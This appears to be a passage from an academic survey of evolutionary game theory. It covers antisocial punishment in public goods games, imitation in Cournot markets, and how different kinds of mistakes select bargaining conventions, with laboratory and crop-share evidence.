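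In these models, punishers can fine only defectors. But in experiments some people pay to punish those who contributed, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, studied a model that permits it. Each strategy combines one of the three actions with separate decisions on whether to punish cooperators, defectors and abstainers, which makes 24 strategies.

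Across 100,000 random sets of payoffs, calculated long-run cooperation under rare mutation averaged 34% without punishment. The average rose to 87% when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, but fell back to 34% when all 24 strategies were allowed.

The cycle through abstention explains the result. Defectors threaten cooperators, abstainers threaten defectors, and cooperators threaten abstainers. Each can use punishment to keep out the type that threatens it, and the three most common strategies do this: abstainers who punish cooperators (22%), cooperators who punish defectors (21%) and defectors who punish abstainers (20%). Cooperation exceeded 65% only when the pot multiplied contributions by a large factor and punishment was nearly harmless, with an average fine of 0.11 compared with 7.45 over all the payoff sets. Heavy fines give cooperators no advantage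 because they protect every strategy equally well.

Rand and Nowak ran two online experiments to look for people who decline to play and then pay to punish the players. In the first, the 32% who took a fixed payment instead of playing an optional game later contributed about 20 cents out of 40 in a compulsory one, compared with 31 cents for the rest. In the second, people who had opted out spent more than others on punishing the highest contributors. These results fit the model's predictions, though a general distrust of groups would produce the same behaviour.

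Rand and Nowak's simulations went up to a mutation rate of 1%, where cooperation was still 34%. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics when anti-social punishment is possible*, by Hauser, Nowak and Rand, extended the test to the high rates at which exploration had rescued cooperation. The objection is even stronger at these rates, because if explorers choose evenly among all the strategies, as many of them punish cooperators as punish defectors. The fines then cancel, and the only payoff difference left is the 0.4 that a defector saves. Punishment did not increase cooperation in either the compulsory or the voluntary game, and this held when the strength of selection was varied a hundredfold.

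Hauser and colleagues also examined a reply by García and Traulsen, who had proposed that abstainers should neither punish nor be punished. Under this rule, cooperation does well again when mutation is rare, because nothing stops cooperators from invading a population of abstainers. But at high exploration rates the exemption backfires, because everyone who plays is exposed to fines from cooperators or defectors, while abstainers escape them all.

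The dispute is about what explorers do. With the payoffs used here, contributing beats defecting only if the share of people who punish defectors is more than 10 percentage points above the share who punish contributors. Traulsen and colleagues assume the second share is zero, and Hauser and colleagues assume the two are equal. Neither assumption comes from data. Rand and Nowak's reanalysis of an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in 16 cities suggests that whom people punish varies from place to place. In the first round, when nobody could yet be retaliating, participants in 11 cities were significantly more likely to punish people who had given less than themselves than people who had given as much or more. In the other five there was no significant difference. Assuming that explorers choose every strategy with equal probability therefore looks reasonable for those five cities, and too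 pessimistic for many of the eleven. Still, the unequal probabilities that García and Traulsen tried in their work on the structure of mutations also reduced cooperation in the punishment game.

Another solution is to let people see which punishment they face before they decide whether to contribute. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, replaced individual punishers with pools that members pay into before the game, some for fining defectors and some for fining cooperators. If agents can't tell which pools exist, the pool against cooperators lowers cooperation by about 6 percentage points, although it is never common. If they can tell, there are 65 possible strategies, and the population settles on a mixture of agents who pay into the pool against defectors and contribute, and agents who pay into no pool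 and contribute only when the pool against defectors exists.

The shares are those at which supporters and opportunists earn the same. In this version the other four members share each contribution, so each member earns 2 when all five contribute. A supporter also pays 0.7 for the pool, so he always earns 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 unless his four partners are all opportunists too, in which case nobody contributes and he earns nothing. If x is the share of opportunists, then 2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3, and x is 77%. The remaining 23% are enough to put a pool in place in 73% of groups. Someone who pays for a pool against cooperators can't invade, because he earns at most 0.8 after his own fine. This cooperation doesn't need the option to abstain either, since agents who would contribute if a pool existed can drift into a population of defectors without earning less. However, García and Traulsen ran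 their simulations at a mutation rate of 0.1%, far below the rates at which antisocial explorers did the most damage.

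## Cournot markets and whose choices a firm can see

Imitators in a public goods game may copy defectors even when contributing would raise their own income. Firms that copy one another within a market can make a similar mistake about how much to produce. In the standard model, which Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838, a few firms make the same good, each firm chooses its output, and the price falls as total output rises.

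Suppose three firms face a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If a firm's two rivals together produce Y, it earns most by producing (90 − Y)/2. All three firms do this when each produces 22.5, which is the Cournot equilibrium. The price is then 32.5 and each firm earns 506.25. In the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, each firm produces 30, the price equals the unit cost of 10, and no firm makes a profit. The firms would earn most as a group by producing 15 each, earning 675 each.

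### Copying the best performer in the same market

Under the rule "imitate the best", a revising firm looks at every firm in its market, itself included, and adopts the output that earned the most. This is imitative logit with all firms as candidates and a noise level η close to zero. Vega-Redondo's *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) proves that if firms follow this rule and occasionally try some other output, the competitive outcome is the only stochastically stable state.

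The reason is that all firms in a market have the same margin between price and cost. If the margin is positive, the firm with the largest output earns the most, and if it is negative, that firm loses the most. The table shows what happens when one firm changes its output and the other two keep theirs fixed.

| Starting point | One firm's move | New price | Its profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
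| All at 22.5, earning 506.25 | up to 30 | 25 | 450 | 337.50 |
| All at 30, earning 0 | down to 22.5 | 17.50 | 168.75 | 225 |
| All at 30, earning 0 | up to 35 | 5 | −175 | −150 |

A firm that raises its output above the Cournot equilibrium level loses profit, but its rivals lose more, so they copy it. A firm that cuts its output from the competitive level of 30 gains profit, but its rivals gain more, so it copies them and returns to 30.

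The same holds for any other output q. If m firms produce 30 and the rest produce q, the margin is (3 − m)(30 − q), and each firm at 30 leads each of the others by (3 − m)(30 − q)², which is positive whether q is above or below 30. A single mistake can therefore move the market from any common output to 30, but leaving 30 takes two mistakes at once. For example, if one firm moves to 40 and another to 25, the price falls to 5 and the firm at 25 loses least. As the mutation rate ε goes to zero, so does the share of time the market spends away from 30. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) gives the corresponding inequality for any number of firms and for unit costs that rise with output.

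Copying doesn't have to be perfect for this. Suppose firms revise one at a time by imitative logit with a positive noise level, and mutants choose all outputs equally often. When mutation is very rare, multiplying the odds of each step, as in the stag hunt, gives the long-run weight of the state in which everyone produces q:

weight of q ∝ exp(−3(q − 30)²/η)

This is a bell curve centred on the competitive output, with a standard deviation of √(η/6), or one unit of output at η = 6. The market has a potential, equal to 90 times total output minus the sum of the three squared outputs and the products of each pair, which is highest when each firm produces 22.5. Direct logit choosers, which choose from the list of outputs, would therefore centre on the Cournot equilibrium instead, at any noise level low enough to keep outputs away from zero.

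Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games in which payoffs depend on a player's own action and the total of all players' actions. These games include contests for a prize and the shared use of a natural resource, where imitation leads to overuse.

### Copying firms that face different rivals

If there are many such markets and each firm sees only firms in the same position elsewhere, copying supports the Cournot equilibrium, because each comparison shows what a firm would gain by changing its own output while its rivals kept theirs. At the Cournot equilibrium, a firm that moves to 30 earns 450 while its counterparts in other markets earn 506.25, so none of them copies it. At the competitive outcome, a firm that cuts its output to 22.5 earns 168.75 while its counterparts earn nothing, so they copy it.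 They don't see the firm's rivals, who gained even more from the cut.

Karl Schlag studied this kind of observation in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998). His agents repeatedly face a choice with uncertain payoffs, and each sees the action and payoff of one other agent facing the same choice. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the population's expected average payoff, whatever the payoffs are. He recommended proportional imitation, which also leads to the replicator equation.

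Copying whoever did better can spread the worse action. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 0.6 seven times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.42. When a safe user and a risky user meet, the safe user switches with probability 0.7 and the risky user with probability 0.3, so the risky action spreads. Under proportional imitation, whoever did worse switches with a probability equal to the payoff gap. The safe user then switches with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the risky user with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The difference, 0.08, equals the gap between the average payoffs, so the rule responds to averages even though no agent learns them.

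Vega-Redondo's and Schlag's models therefore differ in both the copying rule and whom agents observe. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) separated these two effects in *Imitation*. They proved that whom agents observe determines the result for a broad class of rules, in which agents never switch to an action that did worse and sometimes switch to the one that did best. Agents reach the competitive outcome if they see only their rivals, and the Cournot equilibrium if they see only their counterparts in other groups. If they see both, the long-run outcomes range from the Cournot equilibrium to a more competitive outcome.

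One of Schlag's rules for agents who observe two others falls outside this class, because agents who follow it sometimes copy actions that did worse. Under this rule, every output level shared by all firms is a possible long-run outcome, no matter whom agents observe. In the journal version, *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) conclude that differences in information mainly explain the conflicting predictions, and differences in rules explain them to a lesser extent.

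### The laboratory test

The experiment had 162 participants in populations of nine. Each kept one of three roles for all 60 periods, and in every period the computer formed new groups of three, one from each role. Participants chose among five letters, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. The price was 120 minus total output and production cost nothing, so each firm's output was 30 in the Cournot equilibrium and 40 in the competitive outcome. Participants knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two others.

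After each period, participants saw the choices and payoffs of the other two people in their own group, of the two people with their role in other groups, or of both, depending on the treatment. Apesteguia and colleagues reported profits instead of outputs, so the last column gives the output that would yield the same average profit if everyone always produced it. True average outputs were somewhat lower than these figures because total output varied, which lowers average profit.

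| Whom participants saw | Average profit, periods 31–60 | Simulated imitators | Equivalent output each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role, other groups | 805 | 855 | 31.5 |
| Both | 691 | 591 | 33.0 |
| Own group | 605 | 205 | 34.1 |

Profits would be 900 at the Cournot equilibrium and zero at the competitive outcome. The treatments followed the predicted order, with statistically significant differences. But the gap between the two most extreme treatments was less than a third of the gap in simulations where players copied the best performer 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

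The near-Cournot profits of participants who saw other groups don't distinguish copying across groups from random choice. Someone who picked among the five letters at random would produce 29.8 on average, and three such people would earn 855 each, which is also near the Cournot level. However, random choice can't explain the low profits of participants who saw their rivals.

Individual choices give more direct evidence of imitation. Participants chose the previous period's best observed action 41% of the time when they saw their rivals and about 35% when they saw other groups. They switched to an action that had done worse than their own in 8% of all decisions, compared with 16% in simulations of random behaviour with the same overall frequencies. They also experimented often, and when they saw only other groups, 41.5% of their choices were actions that nobody they observed had used. About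 a tenth of participants were nearly pure imitators.

As proportional imitation predicts, people who switched were more likely to adopt the best action when the payoff gap was larger. Widening the gap by 100 points raised the probability by about 5.5 percentage points when they saw rivals and by 2.5 when they saw other groups. However, payoff gaps explained only a small part of the variation.

Participants copied their rivals more readily than their counterparts, who had the same role. This is surprising because participants had not been told that the three roles had the same payoffs, so a counterpart was safer to copy. In the treatment with both kinds of information, 30 of 54 participants said their own group's payoffs had influenced them, and only 19 mentioned the payoffs of people with the same role. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people may be disposed to copy direct competitors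 because it keeps them from falling behind. Such a disposition would favour the kind of copying that destroys profits.

### What firms know about the market

In an earlier experiment, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997, published in a journal in 1999) varied how much firms knew about the market and their rivals. Four firms faced a price of 100 minus total output and a unit cost of 1, so total output is 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome. The same four people played together for 40 periods, and each could revise their output in about two periods out of three.

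| What each firm knew | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Demand and cost, rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and cost, each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| A rough description of the market, each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Its own profit only | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, nothing about the market | 138.9 |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows. Firms in both could calculate their best output or ask the computer to do it, but those that also had information about individual rivals produced 9 units more, which cut the price from about 17 to about 8. High output alone is not evidence of copying, since firms that knew only their own profit also came close to the competitive total. The firms in the last row started with very high outputs and lost money in almost every period.

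Estimates of how individuals adjusted their output show that firms with full information moved partly towards their best reply and partly towards their rivals' average output, and more weakly towards the best performer's output. A minority seemed to copy only the best performer, and Huck and colleagues suspect that these few raised total output. When firms had only a rough description of the market, the best performer's output influenced them most.

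These findings matter for competition policy. Authorities have often let trade associations publish only industry totals, because firms that can watch one another may collude more easily. Huck and colleagues argue that publishing each firm's output and profit would instead increase competition. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition*, again found that markets with firm-level data were more competitive than those with only industry totals.

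Longer experiments cast doubt on this advice. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues gave participants the same kind of information, showing them every firm's output and profit but not describing the market. Markets with two and three firms almost reached the competitive price within 50 periods. Outputs began to fall after about 100 periods, and over 1,200 periods they fell below the Cournot level and kept falling. People who only copied the best performer could not have done this, because a firm that cuts its output always earns less than its rivals while the price exceeds cost.

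### How fragile is the competitive prediction?

Vega-Redondo's firms compare only last period's profits. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, showed that if they also remember at least one earlier period, every output between the Cournot and competitive levels is a long-run outcome. In the three-firm market, a firm that moves from 22.5 to 30 still earns more than its rivals, 450 against 337.50. But the rivals remember that 22.5 earned 506.25 the period before, so they don't copy it.

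The prediction also depends on identical costs. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 9 instead of 10, and all three produce 30. If the cheaper firm cuts its output to 26, the price rises to 14, and it earns 130 while its rivals earn 120. They copy its output, even though it earned more because of its lower cost. Further small cuts can reduce the market's output still more. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run. They also ran experiments with unequal costs and found that the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. A laboratory session may be too short for the rare sequences of mistakes behind the theorem.

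### Markets that mix imitators with other firms

Since people differ in how they decide, several models put imitators in the same market as firms that choose a best reply to their rivals' last outputs. Suppose one imitator produces 30 and the other two firms choose best replies. Those two settle at 20 each, the price is 30, and the imitator earns 600 while each of the others earns 400. The imitator has no reason to change its output, because no firm it sees earns more. Schipper proved in 2009 that imitators earn more than best repliers in the long run, and conjectured that they would take over if firms could change their decision rules.

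Ding and colleagues show that this need not happen. In their model, firms occasionally reconsider their rule and tend to adopt the one with the highest average past profit. Suppose three imitators have each produced 30 for two periods and earned nothing, and one switches to best reply by mistake. That firm cuts its output to 15 and earns 225. The others earn 450 that period, but their average over the three periods is 150, so they may also adopt best reply. The market then moves to the Cournot equilibrium. A firm that switches back to imitation at that equilibrium earns the same as everyone else, so imitation can return by drift.

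If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, the long-run outcomes include both a market where firms best-reply and produce the Cournot output and one where they imitate and produce the competitive output. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the range of outcomes is much wider. In an example with four firms, a Cournot output of 15 and a competitive output of 18, the firms can all end up producing any output from 0 to 60 in the long run, including the one that maximises joint profit.

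Imitators can also steady a market if they copy the average output instead of the best performer's. Lindeman and Ochea (2024), in *Imitation Dynamics in Oligopoly Games with Heterogeneous Players*, chose this rule partly because Huck and colleagues had found that people move towards the average. When all three firms in the example start at 30 and choose best replies at the same time, each firm's output alternates between 15 and 30 forever. If half of a large population of such firms copy the average instead, average output goes from 30 to 22.5 in one step and stays there.

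If a share f of firms choose best replies and markets have n firms, each period multiplies the gap between average output and the Cournot level by 1 − f(n + 1)/2. The gap shrinks if n is below 4/f − 1. With an even split between the two rules, the equilibrium is stable with up to six firms and becomes unstable at about seven.

Lindeman and Ochea then let firms choose between best reply and copying the average by logit, according to each rule's profit minus the cost of using it. At the Cournot equilibrium both rules earn the same profit, so only the costs determine how many firms use each. If best reply costs more, most firms copy the average, and the equilibrium can remain stable in markets with more firms. If copying costs more, they found that output can fluctuate irregularly with only three firms.

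## Contract games and the form that mistakes take

Landlords and tenants need to agree on a lease, but they prefer different ones. A contract game models this with two large groups of equal size, one of tenants and one of landlords. Each tenant is randomly paired with a landlord, and each names a contract. If both name contract i, the tenant earns aᵢ and the landlord earns bᵢ. If they name different contracts, neither earns anything.

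Any contract that everyone uses is then a convention. A tenant may dislike it, but he gains nothing by being the only one to ask for something else. Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, describes such a contract as one that each side expects the other to insist on because it is customary. Apart from occasional mistakes, a reviser in this model picks a best reply to the contracts the other group has been using, rather than copying anyone. Which side gets the better deal in the long run depends on what those mistakes are like.

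### How a convention is overturned

Suppose everyone uses contract i, and then a share m of the tenants ask for contract j by mistake. A landlord who keeps to i earns (1 − m)bᵢ on average, and one who switches to j earns mbⱼ. Switching becomes the better choice once m reaches bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ). Landlords who revise then move to j, the remaining tenants follow them, and j becomes the new convention. Mistaken landlords can overturn contract i in the same way if their share reaches aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ).

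If all mistakes are equally likely, only their number matters. The cost of leaving i for j, as a share of one group, is therefore

the smaller of aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) and bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ)

Under logit choice, each mistake counts in proportion to the payoff it loses. A mistaken tenant loses the whole of aᵢ, because the landlords have not moved yet. The loss stays the same however many tenants have already erred, whereas in the stag hunt mistaken hunters became partners for one another. The tenants' route thus costs aᵢ × bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ) and the landlords' route costs bᵢ × aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ). The cheaper of the two is

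aᵢbᵢ / (the larger of aᵢ + aⱼ and bᵢ + bⱼ)

This assumes that only one group errs. In small groups the total loss can be lower if both do, as Hwang and Newton (2014) show in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*. Suppose five tenants and five landlords use a contract worth 5 to each tenant and 4 to each landlord, when another is worth 7 and 8. Two mistaken tenants would overturn it at a total loss of 10, and three mistaken landlords at a loss of 12. But if two landlords err first, at a loss of 8, a tenant who then errs loses only 0.2, so two mistaken tenants overturn the contract at a total loss of 8.4. Hwang and Newton (2016), in *Payoff Dependent Dynamics and Coordination Games*, prove that when the groups are large, one group repeating one mistake is a good approximation to the way out of a convention with the smallest total loss.

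### Two contracts and three

With two contracts, the logit costs of moving from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1 have the same denominator, so the contract with the larger product aᵢbᵢ is harder to leave, and logit choice selects it.

The answer is the same when all mistakes are equally likely. Let α = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and β = b₁/(b₁ + b₂). The share of mistakes needed to leave contract 1 is the smaller of α and β. For contract 2 it is the smaller of 1 − α and 1 − β, which is 1 minus the larger of α and β. Contract 1 is therefore harder to leave if α + β > 1, which simplifies to a₁b₁ > a₂b₂.

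Adding a third contract breaks the agreement because people can move between two contracts through the third. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) uses an example with contracts worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1), with the tenant's payoff first. The table gives the cost of each move.

| Move | All mistakes equally likely | Logit |
|---|---|---|
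| (5, 60) to (12, 20) | 0.294 | 3.75 |
| (5, 60) to (36, 1) | 0.122 | 4.92 |
| (12, 20) to (5, 60) | 0.250 | 3.00 |
| (12, 20) to (36, 1) | 0.250 | 5.00 |
| (36, 1) to (5, 60) | 0.016 | 0.59 |
| (36, 1) to (12, 20) | 0.048 | 0.75 |

The weight formula from the tit-for-tat example combines these numbers by adding three products, each of two transition probabilities. Every probability here shrinks exponentially with its cost, so the product with the lowest total cost dominates the sum as noise vanishes. For each contract, one therefore picks one move out of each of the other two, so that both end at that contract and the total cost is as low as possible. The contract with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

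With equally likely mistakes, the lowest-total path to (12, 20) runs from (5, 60) to (36, 1) and then to (12, 20), with a total of 0.122 + 0.048 = 0.170. The totals are 0.266 for (5, 60) and 0.372 for (36, 1), so (12, 20) is selected. Under logit choice, the total is 3.00 + 0.59 = 3.59 for (5, 60), 4.34 for (12, 20) and 7.92 for (36, 1), so (5, 60) is selected.

The move from (5, 60) to (36, 1) explains most of the difference. Only 12% of landlords need to offer tenants 36 by mistake before every tenant prefers to ask for it. If all mistakes are equally likely, this is the most likely way to leave (5, 60). But each of those landlords gives up 60, so under logit such offers are extremely rare, and the population is more likely to leave because three-quarters of the tenants give up 5 each.

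Young's 1998 result generalises the case of equally likely mistakes. Suppose there are many closely spaced contracts on a concave frontier, where each further gain for one side means a larger loss for the other. The way to overturn a contract that takes the fewest mistakes is for one side to offer the other its best possible payoff. The share of landlords who must do so is a/(a + the tenants' best payoff), and the share of tenants is b/(b + the landlords' best payoff). The contract that is hardest to leave makes these shares equal, so each side gets the same fraction of its best possible payoff, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. In the example, (12, 20) gives each side a third of its maximum.

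### Mistakes that aim at something

In Young's model, conventions are overturned by the people who lose from the change. For example, landlords accidentally offer tenants a better lease until tenants expect one. Naidu and colleagues (2010) found this implausible as an explanation of how customary crop shares change or how employers come to recognise unions. In the published version of their paper, people err only towards contracts that they would prefer if everyone adopted them. This restriction is one answer to Bergin and Lipman's objection that a model with arbitrary mistakes can select any outcome.

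Intentional mistakes make every convention harder to leave, since the other side has to accept a worse contract. In the three-contract example, 75% of the tenants must hold out for (12, 20) before landlords used to (5, 60) give in. The smallest total of such shares needed to reach a contract from the other two is 1.456 for (5, 60), 1.500 for (12, 20) and 1.689 for (36, 1), so (5, 60) is the long-run convention.

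When contracts lie close together, people hold out for only slightly more, and just over half of a group must do so to overturn the current contract. The excess over one half is about a quarter of the proportional concession they demand. A contract is hardest to overturn when a small step along the frontier in either direction would reduce the losing side's payoff by the same proportion. The contract that meets this condition maximizes the product of the two payoffs, ab, and is the Nash bargaining solution.

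Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, combined intentional mistakes with logit choice. About half of one group must still err to overturn a convention, but each mistake is now weighted by the payoff it loses. If tenants earn a and landlords earn b, the total is roughly a/2 when tenants err and b/2 when landlords do. The poorer side has less to lose, so it overturns the convention more easily. The most durable contract is therefore the one that pays the poorer side as much as possible. On a smooth frontier, this is the Egalitarian solution, in which both sides earn the same.

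Logit mistakes in any direction lead to a new solution, which Hwang and colleagues call the Logit bargaining solution. It maximises ab divided by the larger of two sums, where each sum adds one side's payoff to that side's best possible payoff. The table gives the lowest totals in the three-contract example and the solution that each kind of mistake selects when there are many contracts. The totals are comparable only within a row.

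| Kind of mistake | (5, 60) | (12, 20) | (36, 1) | With many contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, equally likely | 0.266 | 0.170 | 0.372 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| Intentional, equally likely | 1.456 | 1.500 | 1.689 | Nash |
| Any direction, logit | 3.59 | 4.34 | 7.92 | Logit |
| Intentional, logit | 12.31 | 4.50 | 15.18 | Egalitarian |

Under the Logit solution, a group can get less when its maximum payoff rises. Suppose the frontier is a straight line and each side could get at most 100. All four solutions then give 50 to each. If the tenants' maximum rises to 110, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions give tenants 55 and landlords 50, and the Egalitarian solution gives each side 52.4. The Logit solution gives tenants 47.1 and landlords 57.1. The higher maximum makes tenants easier to tempt away from contracts that already treat them well, so those contracts don't last.

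The models also no longer agree in the two-contract case when mistakes are both intentional and logit. For contracts worth (2, 13) and (5, 5), whose payoff products are 26 and 25, the other three kinds of mistake all select (2, 13). Intentional logit selects (5, 5), because the resistance to leaving (2, 13) through tenants' mistakes is only 2 × 13/18 = 1.44, while the resistance to leaving (5, 5) through landlords' mistakes is 5 × 5/7 = 3.57.

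### Unequal groups and other games

These results assume two groups of the same size. With intentional mistakes, a smaller group has an advantage because it needs fewer people to hold out at the same time. If the contracts are (1, 8) and (5, 5) and all intentional mistakes are equally likely, tenants overturn (1, 8) when 8/13 of them hold out, and landlords overturn (5, 5) when 5/6 of them do. With more than about 1.35 tenants for every landlord, the landlords need fewer mistakes, so (1, 8) prevails although it is unequal and has the smaller total. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) use this effect to explain persistent inequality. They find that unequal and inefficient conventions can last if the lower class is large enough and its members' mistakes are intentional enough.

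The logit results also assume that a given payoff loss deters both groups equally. Multiplying all the tenants' payoffs by ten changes the Egalitarian contract but not the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash contracts, because the counts that determine those two depend only on payoff ratios. Likewise, if landlords have a higher noise level than tenants, intentional logit favours landlords, because they hold out more often.

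In contract games, too, both players get nothing if they propose different contracts. By contrast, in the Nash demand game, two people each get what they asked for if their demands fit within the available surplus, so modest demands are safer. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, find that in this game logit mistakes in any direction select the Nash solution, while intentional ones select a more equal division.

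### What people did in the laboratory

Hwang and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 participants at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to test which kind of mistake people make. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played a contract game with five contracts for 200 rounds. Each round, the computer paired each participant with someone from the other group. A participant could change contract with probability 0.9 in three of the sessions and 0.5 in the other two. Participants knew their own payoff from each contract and how many people in the other group had chosen it in the round before. They didn't know the other group's payoffs, so they couldn't apply a norm of fair division from outside the laboratory.

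More than 90% of choices were best replies, and every session settled on a convention. Of the 1,012 other choices, 844 (83%) were intentional mistakes, meaning that the chosen contract was at least as good for the chooser as the best reply. This share alone is weak evidence of intent, because when the best reply is a poor contract for the chooser, most of the others are better. The table therefore compares the share of intentional mistakes with what random choice among the other four contracts would produce.

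| Best reply was the participant's | Mistakes, group 1 | Mistakes, group 2 | Intentional, group 1 | Intentional, group 2 | Intentional if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-worst contract | 11% | 11% | 94% | 97% | 75% |
| Middle contract | 11% | 3% | 94% | 41% | 50% |
| Second-best contract | 2% | 3% | 30% | 55% | 25% |

Intentional mistakes were significantly more common than chance in four of the six cases. The exceptions were group 2 at its middle contract and group 1 at its second-best contract. People also made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, with an extra 100 tokens cutting the odds of a mistake by 27% to 45% across the sessions.

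Hwang and colleagues conclude that the Egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of the four. Their evidence supports both ingredients, but participants responded to payoffs much more weakly than the logit formula requires. Participants earned about 100 tokens a round, and a logit chooser with the estimated sensitivity and that much at stake would pick the best of five contracts only about 25% to 31% of the time, not 90%. If people err rarely and for reasons that have little to do with the stakes, the number of mistakes needed matters more than the payoff lost by making them. That would favour the Nash solution when there are only a few, widely spaced contracts.

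Three sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the contract that is both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the Logit solution, and one on the Egalitarian contract. These outcomes can't resolve the question, because 200 rounds show only where a group first settles, while the theory concerns the time it spends at each convention over a far longer period. In three pilot sessions, participants could see the other group's payoffs and settled on the Egalitarian contract within a few rounds. They may well have brought an egalitarian norm with them.

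### Crop shares in Illinois

Real leases show the kind of custom the theory describes. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 crop-share leases from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. Almost all gave the tenant half, three-fifths or two-thirds of the crop. In the north of the state, 95% of leases split the crop equally. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, 54% gave the tenant two-thirds, 31% gave three-fifths and 14% gave half.

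Soil quality explains the direction of this difference but little else. Within a single county, the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet most used the same split. Tenants in the south also got a larger share than tenants in the north on land of the same quality, although average wages in the south were lower. Other lease terms did not make up for this.

Young and Burke explain the pattern with a logit model in which a landlord cares about his income and about using the same contract as his neighbours. The model has a potential equal to total landlord income plus a constant times the number of neighbouring pairs with matching contracts. In their example, northern soil is better on average, and moving the northern half of the state from a 60% tenant's share to 50% raises landlords' income there by an average of 7.75 per farm. Only farms along the border then have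 neighbours with a different contract, and in a large state these farms are a tiny fraction of the total. Two regional customs therefore have a higher potential than a single one, even when the desire to conform is strong.

The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show who overturned an earlier custom or whether they did so on purpose. It located farms only by county, so Young and Burke also could not estimate the choice rule directly. Their evidence supports the existence of contract conventions but doesn't establish which kind of mistake selects among them.

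## How people revise and err in laboratory populations

A laboratory can record every decision and what the person knew when making it, whereas a survey of leases records which contract people use but not when they depart from it. Blume's *How Noise Matters* examined which features of noise affect long-run selection. In *What noise matters?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Nax (2021) turned this into an empirical question about which kinds of noise people produce.

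Whether a choice counts as an error depends on the rule the player is assumed to follow. Suppose a player cooperates although defectors have been earning more. His choice is an error, or exploration, if his rule is to copy the most successful neighbour, but it can be consistent with a rule of cooperating whenever enough others did.

### Copying on a small grid

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 first-year biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each student had a place on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students played a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, making a single choice to cooperate or defect with all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, two defectors earned 10 cents each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40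 cents and the cooperator nothing. After each round, students saw their four neighbours' choices and payoffs. Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten were reshuffled every round.

The simplest rule to test is strict imitation, in which a player adopts whichever choice earned most among himself and his neighbours. In the 15 fixed groups, 62% of choices fitted this rule at the start. The share that did not fit, initially 38%, fell by about 4% per round to roughly 15% by the end. With two strategies, a random choice fits the rule half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues infer that students chose at random twice as often as they broke the rule, or 76% of the time at first and 30% by the end.

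They also measured exploration when players had nobody different to copy. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection in 28% of cases, though there were only 45 cases. If a mutant chooses at random between the two strategies, including his own, a switching rate of 25% means a mutation rate of 50%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simulated cooperation was strongest at mutation rates of a few per cent or less.

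Payoffs hardly explain these switches, because the two rates are nearly the same even though the incentives are opposite. If his neighbours kept their strategies, the defector who turned to cooperation would go from 40 cents to nothing. The cooperator who turned to defection would go from €1.20 to €1.60, which makes his "mutation" a best reply.

Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi function to cases where at least one neighbour had chosen differently from the player, using the payoff difference between the player and the most successful such neighbour. The fit gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, which corresponds to a noise level η of about 83 cents in a game where a round pays at most €1.60. When they fitted cooperators and defectors separately and added a constant for general reluctance to switch, β was 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors. The table shows the switching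 probabilities that these fits imply.

| Best neighbour with the other strategy earned | Single fit | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.50 less | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| the same | 50% | 53% | 31% |
| €0.50 more | 65% | 61% | 43% |
| €1.00 more | 77% | 69% | 55% |

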